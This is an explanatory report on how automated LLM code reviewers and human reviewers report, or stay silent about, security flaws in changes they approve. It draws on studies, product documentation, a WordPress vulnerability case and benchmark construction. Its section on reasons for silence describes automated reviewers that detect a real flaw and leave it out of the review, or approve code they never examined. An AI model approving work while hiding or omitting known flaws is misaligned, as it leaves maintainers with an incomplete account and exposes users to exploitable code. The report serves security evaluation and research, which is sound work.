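# How well automated code reviewers report the security flaws they approve

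## What does it mean to approve a security flaw, and to report it?

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it is merged into the program. Reviewers look for many kinds of mistakes, including security flaws, or vulnerabilities, which are errors that let an attacker read, alter or shut down something that should be out of reach. Several companies now sell automated reviewers, built on large language models, that read a proposed change and comment on it within seconds or minutes. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, that put the number of changes merged each month at close to 130 million by August 2026.

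A reviewer, human or automated, sometimes approves a change that contains a vulnerability. The reviewer may still name the flaw in writing, which gives anyone who reads the review something to act on. A count of approvals does not distinguish these reviews from ones that never mention the flaw.

### From the diff to the merge

A programmer who wants to change a shared project edits a separate copy of its code and opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that others review before it merges into the project. The reviewer works mainly from the diff, which shows the lines the programmer added and removed in each file. The diff leaves out most of the unchanged code, so a reviewer may not be able to tell from it whether the code that should stop an attacker is in a file the programmer didn't change or doesn't exist.

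On GitHub, a reviewer can attach an inline comment to a line or range of lines and propose replacement text there. According to GitHub's *Reviewing proposed changes in a pull request*, only the reviewer can see these comments until they submit the whole review. When submitting, the reviewer writes a summary and picks one of three decisions, called the verdict. As GitHub defines them, "Comment" gives feedback without approving the change or requesting changes, "Approve" tells the author that the change can be merged, and "Request changes" raises points the author should address first. A review is non-blocking if its verdict is "Approve" or "Comment", since both let the change proceed, and blocking if its verdict is "Request changes".

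Approving a pull request is separate from merging it. Administrators can require approving reviews before anyone merges, and a request for changes from a reviewer with write access then blocks the merge until that same reviewer approves. Without such a rule, a request for changes is purely informational. Owners and administrators can also merge without an approving review, so a blocked change is sometimes merged anyway. An approval applies to the code as it stood at the time. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* advises reviewers that they can dismiss their own review if the pull request has changed significantly since.

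### What automated reviewers can issue

Like human reviewers, automated reviewers produce inline comments, a summary and, in some products, a verdict. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for its product of the same name, describes a process that starts with several agents reading the diff and the surrounding code in parallel. Each agent is a separate run of the language model, assigned a different class of problem. A verification step then checks their candidate findings against what the code does and filters out false alarms. The system removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts them on the relevant lines. It labels each finding "Important" (a bug to fix before merging), "Nit" (a minor issue) or "Pre-existing" (a bug that was in the project before the pull request).

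Products differ in whether they may approve code, and the rules changed during 2026. GitHub's reviewer, Copilot, leaves a "Comment" review by default, which does not count towards required approvals. On 1 September, GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) that administrators can let it approve. The option is off by default, and administrators control it for an enterprise, an organisation or a single repository (one project's store of code). When it is on, Copilot's approval counts towards the required number as a teammate's would, and it lapses when the author adds new code. The feature is still a public preview. In its guide to reviewing pull requests, GitHub states that Copilot reviews do not count towards merge requirements, but this is not true where administrators have turned approvals on.

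CodeRabbit, a commercial reviewer with more than 300,000 installations listed on GitHub's marketplace, has a similar setting, also off by default. When it is on, CodeRabbit requests changes if it has a blocking finding and approves if the pull request meets its requirements. This approval counts towards the required number of approvals. Cursor's *PR Routing & Approval* describes an agent that can approve low-risk changes but "does not replace a full code review". Cursor's documentation does not state whether the agent's approvals count towards a required number. A smaller product, cubic, can be set to comment only, to comment and show what it would have approved, or to submit a real GitHub approval.

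Other tools only comment. Anthropic's reviewer neither approves nor blocks a pull request, and the status it attaches is always neutral. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* says the tool doesn't approve because "that's still a human call". Cursor's *Bugbot*, which looks for bugs and security issues, leaves comments and a status that is neutral by default when it has findings. A project that requires the Bugbot check can therefore still merge code with open findings, unless someone has configured the check to fail. GitLab's proposal *Support request for changes and approvals with Duo Code Review* would let its reviewer request changes and approve.

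Commenting and approving are less distinct in practice than in the settings. Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve, even where Copilot cannot approve it, though GitHub notes that the assessment alone does not affect merge requirements. Bugbot reports "success" when it has found no issues and none of its earlier comments remain open. A hurried colleague may well treat either signal as permission to merge.

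Testers face the same problem when a tool gives no verdict and they have to assign one. Chen and colleagues counted a CodeRabbit review as a block if it contained an actionable security finding rated Critical or Major. In the live product, with approvals turned on and other settings at their defaults, CodeRabbit withholds approval for an actionable finding of any severity. A minor but correct security comment would therefore count as non-blocking in the test but would hold up approval in a real project. When a tool only comments, testers can check whether a non-blocking review named the flaw, but calling that review an approval is their own interpretation.

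### Four outcomes for one flaw

Suppose an online shop adds a page that displays an invoice. The new code checks that the visitor has logged in, fetches the invoice whose number appears in the web address, and shows it. It doesn't check that the invoice belongs to the visitor, so any customer can read other people's invoices by changing the number. The table gives four invented reviews of this change.

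| Outcome | What the reviewer writes | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked and named | "Any logged-in user can open any invoice by changing the number. Compare the invoice's owner with the visitor first." | The author adds the ownership check. |
| Blocked but not named | "The page crashes when the invoice number is missing. Please handle that case." | The author repairs the crash. Every customer can still read every invoice. |
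| Approved and named | "Any logged-in user can open any invoice. Acceptable for the staff-only trial; add an ownership check before customers get access." | The flaw goes in, and the team knows about it. |
| Approved but not named | "Clear and well tested. Consider a shorter function name." | The flaw goes in, and the team has no warning. |

The third row is a reported approval and the fourth an unreported approval. Only the third contains a mention, which is a statement in the delivered review that identifies the target vulnerability. The target vulnerability is the particular flaw that testers chose beforehand and expect the reviewer to name. A general warning about security does not count as a mention. "Check authorisation on this page" would suit hundreds of pages, and the shop's programmer could answer it truthfully by pointing to the login check. Chen and colleagues likewise rule out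 a label such as "authorization issue" and require the affected behaviour, the missing or violated security condition, and the consequence. Amro and Alalfi (2025), in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, tested an early version of Copilot's reviewer and similarly distinguished direct statements ("This may be an SQL injection") from indirect ones, such as generic advice on validating input.

Security specialists also have shared labels for flaws. A CVE is a public identifier for one disclosed vulnerability. A CWE is a category of weakness, such as CWE-79 for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a script to run in someone else's browser. A reviewer can name the invoice flaw without citing either label. Static analysis is an older form of automated checking, in which a program searches code for patterns described in its rules, without running the code.

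Chen and colleagues describe a case from a production project that closely resembles the second row of the table. A pull request accepted an identifier supplied by the user, and existing code that the pull request did not change used it to look up saved data without checking that the data belonged to the current project. Users could therefore reach data from other projects. An automated reviewer blocked the change, but cited a different issue, which concerned how the user's side of the software displayed secrets. A test that scores only verdicts would count this as a success, even though fixing the reported issue would have left the other projects' data exposed.

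It can be reasonable to approve a flaw after naming it. As long as only staff can reach the invoice page, the harm is small and the severity low. The shop may have accepted the risk, meaning that someone with the authority to do so weighed the likely damage against the harm from delaying the change. Or the author may have promised to add the ownership check in a second pull request because the first one fixes something more urgent. These decisions depend on facts about the business that are seldom in the code. One reason to report the flaw in writing is that someone who knows those facts can then overrule the reviewer.

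How often a tool can produce a reported approval depends partly on its settings. CodeRabbit lets administrators raise the threshold so that only Critical findings block a change, while Major findings appear as advice and the tool still approves. The administrator has in effect accepted the risk of every future Major finding without seeing any of them, a much less informed decision than the one about the invoice trial. PRGuard, an experimental reviewer built by Chen and colleagues, follows a stricter rule. It blocks if it has validated any vulnerability, comments if it has only a weaker suspicion, and approves otherwise. If a tool with this rule approves a vulnerable change, it will almost always do so without reporting the flaw, because it approves only when it has no findings left to report.

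Approving a flaw can be a bad decision even if the reviewer reports it. It would be one if a reviewer wrote the same warning about invoices just before a public launch and still approved the code. Comments on merged code are also easy to forget. According to CodeRabbit's list of product changes (2026), administrators have been able since 5 October 2026 to block a merge while security comments above a chosen severity remain unresolved, but only if they also make the check a requirement on GitHub.

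### Three reasons for silence

A reviewer may approve a flaw without reporting it because it did not notice the flaw, because it noticed the flaw but judged it harmless, or because it noticed the flaw and left it out of the review. Here, an automated reviewer "noticed" a flaw if the flaw appeared somewhere in the work it did before producing the final review, for example as a candidate finding.

On the invoice page, a reviewer that missed the flaw saw a login check in the new lines and did not consider whose invoice it was. A reviewer may also approve a change without examining it. If a project's filters exclude every changed file, CodeRabbit skips the content of the review but can still approve, unless administrators have set a risk limit. Administrators can also let it approve pull requests it deliberately did not review, for instance because the diff was too large. Cursor's approval agent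 can use findings from Bugbot and a separate security reviewer, but if either has skipped the latest version of the code or not started on it, the agent decides without that reviewer's findings.

A reviewer that judged the flaw harmless did detect the missing ownership comparison, but it may have concluded that another part of the program must make the comparison before the page loads. Such conclusions are sometimes right. The verification step in Anthropic's product is meant to remove findings in those cases, but it also removes a true finding when the conclusion is wrong.

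In the remaining case, the reviewer identified the flaw as real but did not report it to the author. Ordinary settings can cause this. On GitHub, OpenAI's Codex flags only issues that it rates P0 or P1, its most urgent grades. Anthropic suggests that projects with too many trivial comments cap them at five "Nits" and give only a count of the rest in the summary. If the system underrated a real flaw as a Nit and listed it sixth, the author would see it only as part of that count. Both a poor judgement of severity and a reporting rule would cause this omission, so the boundary with the previous case is not sharp. The useful test is whether the system concluded that there was no harm, or identified a harm and did not report it.

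The text of the review does not show which of these happened, because "clear and well tested" reads the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, an investigator needs a record of the reviewer's intermediate steps. PRGuard saves the output of each stage, including which candidate vulnerabilities it validated, downgraded or rejected, so an investigator can check whether a missed flaw was ever a candidate. CodeRabbit discloses neither its model nor its intermediate reasoning, so Chen and colleagues could compare only its final output.

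Amro and Alalfi gave Copilot a version of Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, that contained many known vulnerabilities. Copilot reviewed 878 of the 898 changed files and posted no comments. The researchers suspected that the model had been trained on too little low-level C code and could not follow how the program handles memory, which would mean it failed to detect the flaws. That is plausible for a preview version from early 2025, but Copilot could also have found some of the flaws and discarded them. The remedy depends on which happened. Access to more of the surrounding code might help a reviewer that missed the flaw, while a lower reporting threshold helps only if the reviewer had already found it.

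## How often do human reviewers mention security problems in code they accept?

Human reviewers seldom write about security. It was the subject of 0.14% of review comments in one large collection and 1.8% in another. It is harder to establish how often reviewers mention a flaw in a change they then accept, because most researchers start from the comments and so miss the flaws that nobody mentioned.

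The evidence comes from two kinds of research. In a comment study, researchers collect reviewers' comments and pick out those about security. In an escape study, they start with vulnerabilities found after merging and trace each one back to the review that approved the code.

### How rare security comments are

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Security Defect Detection via Code Review*, collected 432,585 comments that people wrote between January 2017 and June 2022 while reviewing changes to four open-source projects. Two of the projects, Nova and Neutron, are part of OpenStack, which is software for running cloud services, and the other two, Qt Base and Qt Creator, are part of Qt, a toolkit for building graphical programs. They searched the comments for 122 keywords, such as "overflow", "leak" and "permission", and got 20,995 hits. They then read the hits along with the surrounding discussion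 and code, and kept 614 that clearly concerned security and fitted a CWE category.

Those 614 comments are 0.14% of the total (calculated from the counts; the paper gives "less than 1%") and 2.9% of the keyword hits. The low yield is unsurprising because the keywords include everyday programming words such as "string" and "form". The search would also miss any security comment that contains none of the 122 keywords, such as the invented invoice comment quoted earlier, "Any logged-in user can open any invoice by changing the number", so 614 is a minimum.

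Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SeRe*, used a trained classifier instead of keywords. Of 373,824 review instances from popular GitHub projects in five programming languages, the classifier labeled 6,732, or 1.8%, as security-related. That is more than ten times the share in OpenStack and Qt, but the two figures do not measure quite the same thing, because the researchers instructed the classifier to check whether the reviewer had identified security *or stability* issues. The projects and languages also differ, and the researchers tuned the classifier to avoid false positives, even though it would then miss some security-related reviews. They also cite an earlier study by di Biase and colleagues, which put the share at about 1% in Chromium, the project behind the Chrome browser.

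Härtel (2026), in *Agentic Repository Mining*, describes earlier work in which he trained a language model to sort a much larger collection, four million GitHub reviews, by whether they discussed a potential security defect. For the 2026 paper he drew a sample with roughly equal numbers of "yes", "no" and "unclear" reviews, and 135 remained after exclusions. Because he balanced the sample, its 49 "yes" reviews do not indicate how common such reviews are. The "unclear" class means that even a close reader cannot always tell whether a comment concerns security. Härtel also examined 100 cases, across four labelling tasks, in which language models disagreed with the human labels. Some disagreements came from ambiguous definitions, and others from labels that people had assigned with too little context.

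Most changes contain no vulnerability, so the share of security comments would be low even if reviewers named every flaw they were shown. To tell whether a low share reflects poor reviewing, one would need to know how many of the changes had flaws.

### When someone names a flaw and the project merges it anyway

Comment studies are more useful for learning what happens after a reviewer raises a problem. Yu and colleagues found 614 comments, 75 from the developers of the changes and 539 from reviewers. All of their results on outcomes are based on the 539 reviewer comments.

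Developers resolved 355 of these (65.9%) and left 161 unresolved (29.9%). In the remaining 23 cases, the developer had promised a later fix, and the researchers could not find out whether it was made. "Resolved" includes flaws repaired before merging, flaws in changes that the developer abandoned, since that code never reached the project, and flaws that the developer said another change had fixed. According to Yu and colleagues, the 161 unresolved flaws went into the projects' code.

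The outcome varied with what the reviewer had asked for. The bottom figure in the table follows by subtraction from the paper's totals.

| What the reviewer did | Comments | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for a fix and proposed one | 251 | 204 (81.3%) |
| Asked for a fix without proposing one | 39 | 24 (61.5%) |
| Pointed out the flaw and asked for nothing | 210 | 125 (59.5%) |
| Advised ignoring the flaw | 39 | 2 (5.1%) |

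Reviewers probably find it easier to propose a fix when the flaw is easy to repair, and developers would repair more of those flaws in any case. This weakens the case for always proposing a fix, which Yu and colleagues lean towards. In the table, warnings without a fix were the second most common kind of comment, after those that proposed a full fix, and most flaws that received only a warning were still resolved.

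The 39 cases in the bottom row are the closest to the case of the invoice reviewer who wrote that the flaw was acceptable for a staff-only trial. In each, the reviewer named the problem but advised against fixing it, and the developer nearly always followed that advice.

The 161 unresolved comments are the best available human counterpart to reported approvals, but the match is loose. One change can attract several comments, so they may cover fewer than 161 changes. The 23 promises probably belong with them, since the flaw was presumably still there when the change was accepted. Adding them would raise the share from 29.9% to 34.1%. The count may also be too high, because nobody independently confirmed that all 161 flaws were real. Some developers replied that the flaw did not exist, and some of them may have been right.

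Some comments in the set also would not count as mentions. In one thread on Neutron, the reviewer only suspected that the change needed "security groups", which are rules that control network traffic. The developer asked why and saw no need for them. Yu and colleagues list this as a disagreement over a security defect, but a reader could not tell from the reviewer's comment what an attacker might do.

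In 64 of the 161 unresolved cases (39.8%), neither side gave a clear reason for leaving the flaw in place. Those 64 cases make up 11.9% of all flaws that reviewers raised. The paper's discussion section describes flaws as left unresolved without a reason "in 40% of the cases", which a reader could misread as 40% of all flaws raised. The paper's percentages for each reason are based on only the 97 cases with a stated reason.

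| Reason for not fixing the flaw | Cases | Share of the 97 with a reason | Share of all 161 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not worth fixing now | 44 | 45.4% | 27.3% |
| Developer and reviewer disagreed | 33 | 34.0% | 20.5% |
| No clear solution | 11 | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| Outside the scope of the change | 6 | 6.2% | 3.7% |
| Users should make the right choice | 2 | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| No time to rework the change | 1 | 1.0% | 0.6% |

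Participants had various reasons for judging a flaw "not worth fixing now". Sometimes they thought it was harmless or would be triggered only in very unusual circumstances. Sometimes fixing it would have taken too much work or caused problems elsewhere. One Qt developer left a flaw in example code because the fix would have added so much code that the example would be hard to follow. In Nova, participants agreed in a separate chat that the behaviour was acceptable. These reasons resemble the defensible ones for approving the invoice page. The judgements may not have been sound, however, and the study did not follow the merged flaws to see if any caused harm.

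The kinds of flaw matter for any comparison with automated reviewers, because most of the 539 comments concerned problems that many programmers would call ordinary bugs. Race conditions, in which the result depends on the timing of two operations, accounted for 210 comments, crashes for 123 and resource leaks for 59, which is 73% in total. Only 31 comments concerned improper access, the category that would include the invoice flaw, and developers resolved 17 of them. None concerned SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query. Yu and colleagues suggest that infrastructure projects like these handle less input directly from users and so contain fewer such flaws. That may be right, but there would also be no comments about SQL injection if reviewers had overlooked it.

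### Starting from the flaws that got through

In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) studied Chromium OS, an open-source operating system, and compared reviews that caught a security flaw with reviews that approved one. They used a case-control study, a design from medicine in which researchers select one group of people with a disease and another without, then look back for differences between them.

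To find reviews that caught a security flaw, Paul and colleagues searched 404,878 review requests from March 2011 to March 2019 for comments with security keywords and found 7,572. Two researchers discarded the comments that were plainly about something else and inspected the remaining 1,337 in detail. They counted a flaw as caught only if a reviewer had pointed it out, they agreed with the reviewer after reading the code, and the developer had acknowledged it, either in words ("Good catch") or by making the change. This gave 516 reviews.

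For the other group, Paul and colleagues started with 591 fixed security defects from the project's bug tracker and kept the 239 whose fixes had gone through the project's own review system. They traced each fix back to the commits (recorded sets of changes) that had introduced the flaw, using a tool that shows which commit last altered a given line. They traced any lines the fix had changed or deleted. When a fix only added code, they traced the lines on either side, because security fixes often add a missing check just before a risky operation. After correcting the results by hand, they had 374 commits and the 374 reviews that had approved them.

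The researchers collected each group by a different method, so the groups' relative sizes depend on how many cases each method happened to produce. Combining the groups therefore doesn't show that Chromium OS reviewers catch 58% of flaws. The useful comparison is between kinds of flaw, and the table gives the main categories.

| Weakness | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that approved it |
|---|---|---|
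| Use of a potentially dangerous function | 53 | 0 |
| Improper shutdown or release of a resource | 71 | 4 |
| Improper synchronisation | 109 | 13 |
| Race condition | 73 | 10 |
| Incorrect calculation | 65 | 17 |
| Access outside the bounds of a memory buffer | 42 | 16 |
| Exposure of a resource to the wrong parties | 15 | 35 |
| Improper access control | 8 | 58 |
| Improper input validation | 9 | 72 |
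| Use of a resource after its release or expiry | 3 | 62 |
| Insufficient verification of data authenticity | 0 | 13 |

The 15 categories in the paper's full list add up to 512 and 353 reviews, so the list leaves out 25 of the 890 without explanation. Those 25 are too few to change the pattern.

Paul and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much a reviewer must know to spot each kind of flaw. Anyone who knows the programming language C can spot a call to `strcpy`, which copies text without checking that it fits, from a single line. A reviewer may have to follow a piece of memory through several files to see that a program uses it after releasing it. Access control problems can require similar knowledge, as in the invoice example. They say input validation problems often become clear only when someone runs the program.

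The explanation is convincing, but the selection method probably exaggerates the contrast. The search keywords included `strcpy`, "race" and "overflow", so the search was well suited to finding reviews that caught those flaws. A comment about a missing ownership check might contain no keyword at all. A risky function call that never causes trouble may also never enter the bug tracker, so it would not be counted as missed. Both effects make dangerous functions look more likely to be caught. They are unlikely to explain the whole difference between synchronisation flaws (109 caught, 13 missed) and access control flaws (8 caught, 58 missed).

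The researchers also tested which features of a review were associated with catching the flaw. They started with 18, dropped those that largely duplicated others, and put the remaining 12 into a logistic regression, which estimates the odds of an outcome from several factors at once. Nine of the associations were statistically significant. The number of directories touched had the most explanatory power, and reviewers were less likely to catch the flaw when a change touched more directories. They were more likely to catch it if they had done a large share of the file's earlier reviews, and if they and the developer had often reviewed each other's work.

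Reviewers had 4.55 times the odds of catching a flaw if developers had marked the change as a bug fix. The paper describes this as "4.55 times more likely", which overstates the effect because odds are not probabilities. If reviewers caught half of the flaws in other changes, this ratio would mean they caught about 82% of the flaws in bug fixes.

Reviewers who had taken part in more reviews overall were slightly less likely to catch a flaw, perhaps because they were tired or hurried, or because ordinary reviewing does not teach security. The number of reviewers made no detectable difference.

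Reviewers caught security flaws more often in longer reviews, which Paul and colleagues take as a reason not to rush. But reviews may also have been longer because reviewers found flaws. The developer then has to repair the code and resubmit it, and the study counted review time until the change was merged or abandoned. A study of finished reviews cannot separate these explanations.

*Less Is More* (Braz and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that varied the help reviewers received. According to Yu and colleagues, reviewers explicitly told to focus on security were much more likely to find security defects, and adding a security checklist to those instructions brought no further improvement. Some reviewers who don't mention a security flaw in an ordinary review may therefore have been able to find it but were looking for something else.

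### Why comment studies cannot count silence

The mention rate among approvals is the share of all approvals of vulnerable changes in which the reviewer reported the flaw. Yu and colleagues come close to counting the approvals with a reported flaw, but the total number of approvals of vulnerable changes can't be determined from a collection of comments.

The mention rate can't be calculated from comments alone, because it also depends heavily on how many flawed changes reviewers accepted without mentioning the flaws. Suppose each of the 161 unresolved comments in OpenStack and Qt refers to a different accepted change with a real flaw. If reviewers had silently accepted another 161 flawed changes, the rate would be 50%, but with another 1,610 it would be 9%.

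The 31 comments on improper access likewise don't show whether such flaws were rare in OpenStack and Qt or whether reviewers overlooked most of them. Access control flaws were among those that Chromium OS reviewers most often approved, which makes the second explanation more plausible, but the projects differ too much to settle the question.

Escape studies have the advantage of including flaws whether or not a reviewer wrote about them. But researchers can trace only the flaws that someone eventually found, and people look harder for some kinds than for others. Both sorts of study miss flaws that nobody has discovered.

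The Chromium OS study also doesn't give a mention rate. Its 516 successful reviews are mostly cases in which the developer repaired the code, so they are not approvals of vulnerable changes. The other 374 reviews are approvals, and Paul and colleagues treat them all as having missed the flaw. The procedure they describe doesn't include reading those 374 threads to see whether a reviewer had raised the flaw and let it pass. Reviewers probably didn't mention the flaw in most of them, but in a few, people may have discussed the problem and merged the change anyway, as in the Qt and Nova cases.

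Someone could work out the missing figure for that sample by reading the threads. Paul and colleagues cite a study by Munaiah and colleagues, who analysed the language of Chromium reviews. Reviews that missed a vulnerability tended to contain more sentiment, less inquisitive discussion and simpler sentences. The analysis doesn't show whether anyone in those reviews had named the flaw.

### The WordPress change behind CVE-2026-63030

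The public record of one recent flaw does allow such a reading. In July 2026, the developers of WordPress, software for building and running websites, released fixes for two vulnerabilities that together let an anonymous visitor run code on a site, according to The Hacker News' *New wp2shell WordPress Core Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code* (2026). The official record for one of them, MITRE's *CVE-2026-63030*, lists the affected versions as 6.9 up to 6.9.4 and 7.0 up to 7.0.1. Its entry in the US government's vulnerability database, NVD's *CVE-2026-63030*, links to a federal catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited.

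In *Could Code Review Have Prevented WP2Shell?*, Zhang traces the flaw to a pull request that WordPress merged in 2025. The article appears on the website of Hacktron, a security company with a commercial interest in the question, but WordPress's records support tracing the flaw to that pull request.

The pull request was meant to fix a bug. WordPress lets other programs bundle several requests into one message, called a batch. In *HTTP 500 in `wp-json/batch` with specific arguments*, the contributor bor0 reported that a batch containing a malformed web address caused a fatal error, and offered a patch. SergeyBiryukov (2025) committed the merged version on 14 August in *Changeset 60635*. It adds a few lines to the code that checks each request in turn. If a request is malformed, the new lines record an error and move on to the next one.

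The program keeps one list of the requests, another of the check results and a third of the handlers, the pieces of code that will carry out each request. For a malformed request, the patch adds an entry to the list of results but none to the list of handlers, so every later handler sits one place too early. If the first of three requests is malformed, the program checks the second request against the rules for its own handler but runs it with the handler meant for the third. An attacker can use this mismatch to get a request past checks that should have stopped it. The Hacker News describes the same mechanism and reports that it first appeared in version 6.9, the release for which WordPress had scheduled the patch.

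On 30 May 2025, SirLouen (2025) wrote in a test report under the same ticket title that the patch worked as expected and that its automated test correctly represented the reported problem. SirLouen also suggested restructuring the code so that it could report more kinds of error, and marked the ticket "changes-requested". When bor0 tried the suggestion, six automated tests failed. SirLouen looked into the failures, concluded that the original patch could stay unchanged, removed the label and wrote, "I would confirm now that this is ready." The discussion was otherwise careful, but nobody on the ticket raised a security concern, so on that record the change was an unreported approval.

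The automated test could not have exposed the flaw, because its batch contains a single malformed request and no later request that the program could send to the wrong handler.

A reviewer could have noticed the problem from the diff, because the new lines that skip ahead are directly above the line that adds an entry to the list of handlers. But the diff does not show the later code that matches requests to handlers by position, so the reviewer would have had to know, or check, that the lists must stay the same length. Paul and colleagues found that Chromium OS reviewers tended to miss flaws that depend on wider context. Their other measures suggested that reviewers were more likely to catch this flaw, since the change was a bug fix and touched only two files. One case does not overturn a statistical association, but it shows that reviewers can still miss a flaw in a small bug fix.

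The consequences were harder to foresee than the mistake, because attackers could reach the database only by also using CVE-2026-60137, a flaw that Zhang traces to a separate change meant to improve caching. A reviewer could have given a useful warning without predicting that combination, by writing that one malformed request makes later requests run under the wrong handler and escape the checks meant for that handler.

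A comment study would have found no security remarks in this ticket, but an escape study could trace the July 2026 fix back to the August 2025 changeset.

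## How do testers know which flaw a reviewer should have named?

The WordPress pull request would make a useful test for an automated reviewer because testers now know what a good review of it should have contained. Any such test needs ground truth, a record of which flaw a change contains and why it is a flaw. Someone must make that record independently of the review being tested.

Testers have six main ways of knowing which flaw a change contains. They can trace a disclosed flaw to the change that introduced it, reverse a security fix, withhold part of a fix, plant a flaw, accept a static analyser's finding, or prove a new flaw with a working demonstration. The methods differ in how certain the tester can be of the flaw and in how closely the change resembles one a programmer would submit.

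### Tracing a disclosed flaw to its origin

Public records of a vulnerability often link to the fix but seldom to the change that introduced the flaw, so researchers work backwards from the fix, as Paul and colleagues did for Chromium OS. The standard method, SZZ, named after its inventors' initials, traces only the lines the fix deleted. This relies on the assumption that those lines caused the flaw, which is often wrong.

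Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits*, traced 557 recent vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs by hand to the commits that introduced them, then compared the results with those of SZZ. SZZ found the right commit for 42% of the vulnerabilities, and only 18% of the commits it flagged were right. In 87 cases the fix had deleted nothing, so SZZ had no lines to trace. The researchers' own method, which follows the variables that a fix checks or corrects, found the right commit for 73% of the vulnerabilities, but most of the commits it flagged were still wrong.

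Fixes also contain unrelated edits. *MAS-SZZ* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a fix to Apache Syncope, a program for managing user accounts, that changed eight blocks of code across five files. Only one block concerned the flaw, adding security answers and login tokens to a list of fields that nobody may search by. Tracing the other seven could lead to commits unrelated to the vulnerability.

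Checking by hand removes many of these errors. *VulContextBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited 307 candidate changes, some of which other researchers had already reviewed, and kept 111. A change was kept only if the flaw had a CVE and a fix, the change first made the code vulnerable, it did more than move or reformat code, and an attacker could reach the flaw at that point. Candidates most often failed because they were only the last to edit lines that were already vulnerable. Some of the 196 rejections were not tracing errors, since the researchers also dropped changes whose flaws became reachable only later.

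A working demonstration can confirm that a change introduced a flaw. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, collected 265 real changes from nine projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. Where they could, they ran an input that triggers the flaw on three versions of the program, from before the change, after the change and after the repair. Only the second version was supposed to fail. Automated checks, mostly of this kind, settled 217 cases, and people decided the other 48. But a language model wrote the explanations of the flaws, and the researchers did not check all of them by hand.

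Programmers made these changes in real projects, which then merged them, so they are the most realistic material for a test. But, as in escape studies, flaws that nobody has found are missing, and some researchers narrow the selection further. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to assess whether a reviewer could reasonably have spotted each bug, and discarded those rated undetectable. This is fair to the reviewers under test, but it removes many of the flaws most likely to go unreported, so the test will probably understate how often that happens.

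### Building a vulnerable change from a fix

A tester can avoid tracing by reversing a security fix. If the fix for the invoice page added a comparison between the invoice's owner and the visitor, the tester submits a change that deletes the comparison. The tester then knows which lines matter and, from the published advisory, why. But few programmers submit a change that only removes a security check, and the reviewer can see the deleted check in the diff. The programmer who made the original mistake added a page and never wrote the check. Yang and colleagues criticise tests built from fixes because the diff centres on the repaired code.

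Withholding part of a fix is closer to an ordinary oversight. The real fix to Memos, a note-taking program, involved six places in the code that matter for enforcing permissions. To build one case, Chen and colleagues left out the check that compares an attachment's creator with the current user and kept the rest. The reviewer has to notice that the check is missing. The method fails if the missing check makes no difference, for instance because another check already stops the attacker. The researchers set aside a case from another project because they could not show that an attacker could reach the unprotected code independently.

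Projects sometimes fix a security flaw incompletely and finish the fix in a later patch. A tester can reconstruct the code as it stood between the two patches to get a real example of an incomplete fix.

With any of these methods, the tester still has to read the fix. Many vulnerability datasets label every function as vulnerable if a security fix changed it, even if the programmer changed it for another reason. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025) cites earlier research that found that 20% to 71% of the labels in widely used datasets were inaccurate.

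### Planted flaws and analyser findings

Planting a flaw gives the tester the most control. The tester, or a language model, edits sound code to make it vulnerable, and the edit shows which flaw the reviewer should name. But the edit may not create a real flaw. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) used an existing set of artificial flaws, and only about 4% of the candidates produced the same failures as the real vulnerabilities they imitated. Even the error messages had to match, so some of the other candidates may have been real flaws of a different kind.

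Planted code can also look out of place. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) injected flaws into code from GitHub and acknowledged that a sudden change of style might reveal them. A reviewer that uses such clues would score better in the test than in real work.

Testers who need many cases quickly can run a static analyser and treat its findings as the correct answers. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) does this with Semgrep. In accepted pull requests written by OpenAI's Codex, Semgrep flagged 29 instances of path traversal, in which an attacker reaches files outside the permitted folder. It flagged nothing in the rejected ones. This suggests that reviewers let flaws through, but only if Semgrep's findings were correct.

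Analysers are often wrong. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026), Semgrep matched human labels on 65% of code samples, and CodeQL, another analyser, on 61%. For *Minimizing False Positives in Static Bug Detection via LLM-Enhanced Path Feasibility Analysis* (2025), programmers with more than five years' experience found that 45 of 364 warnings from three analysers were true bugs. All 25 warnings about memory used after its release were wrong. Results can be much better when researchers choose rules to suit their samples. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) used 41 CodeQL rules, some of them written for the test scenarios, and the results of a manual check differed from CodeQL's on only three of 40 outputs.

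The flaws an analyser misses are harder to notice than its false alarms. Chen and colleagues ran CodeQL's standard security rules on 21 vulnerable changes, and the rules found none of the target vulnerabilities. An answer key made with those rules would have left out all 21 flaws, and a reviewer that approved the changes without reporting a flaw would have appeared correct.

### How MalPR-Bench combines the methods

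Chen and colleagues used several of these methods to build MalPR-Bench, a five-tier set of 89 vulnerable changes and 50 benign controls from 44 repositories. The benign controls are matching changes without the target vulnerability.

| Tier | Source of the vulnerable changes | Vulnerable changes | Benign controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Incomplete fixes from project histories | 14 | 0 |
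| Self-generalization | Incomplete fixes from the histories of other projects | 19 | 6 |
| Pool A | Real fixes with one check withheld | 7 | 7 |
| Pool B | Real fixes with one check reversed | 37 | 37 |
| Discovery | New flaws with working demonstrations | 12 | 0 |

The researchers used the development tier to build the store of security knowledge that their own reviewer, PRGuard, draws on, so they left that tier out of the results and tested PRGuard on the other 75 vulnerable changes.

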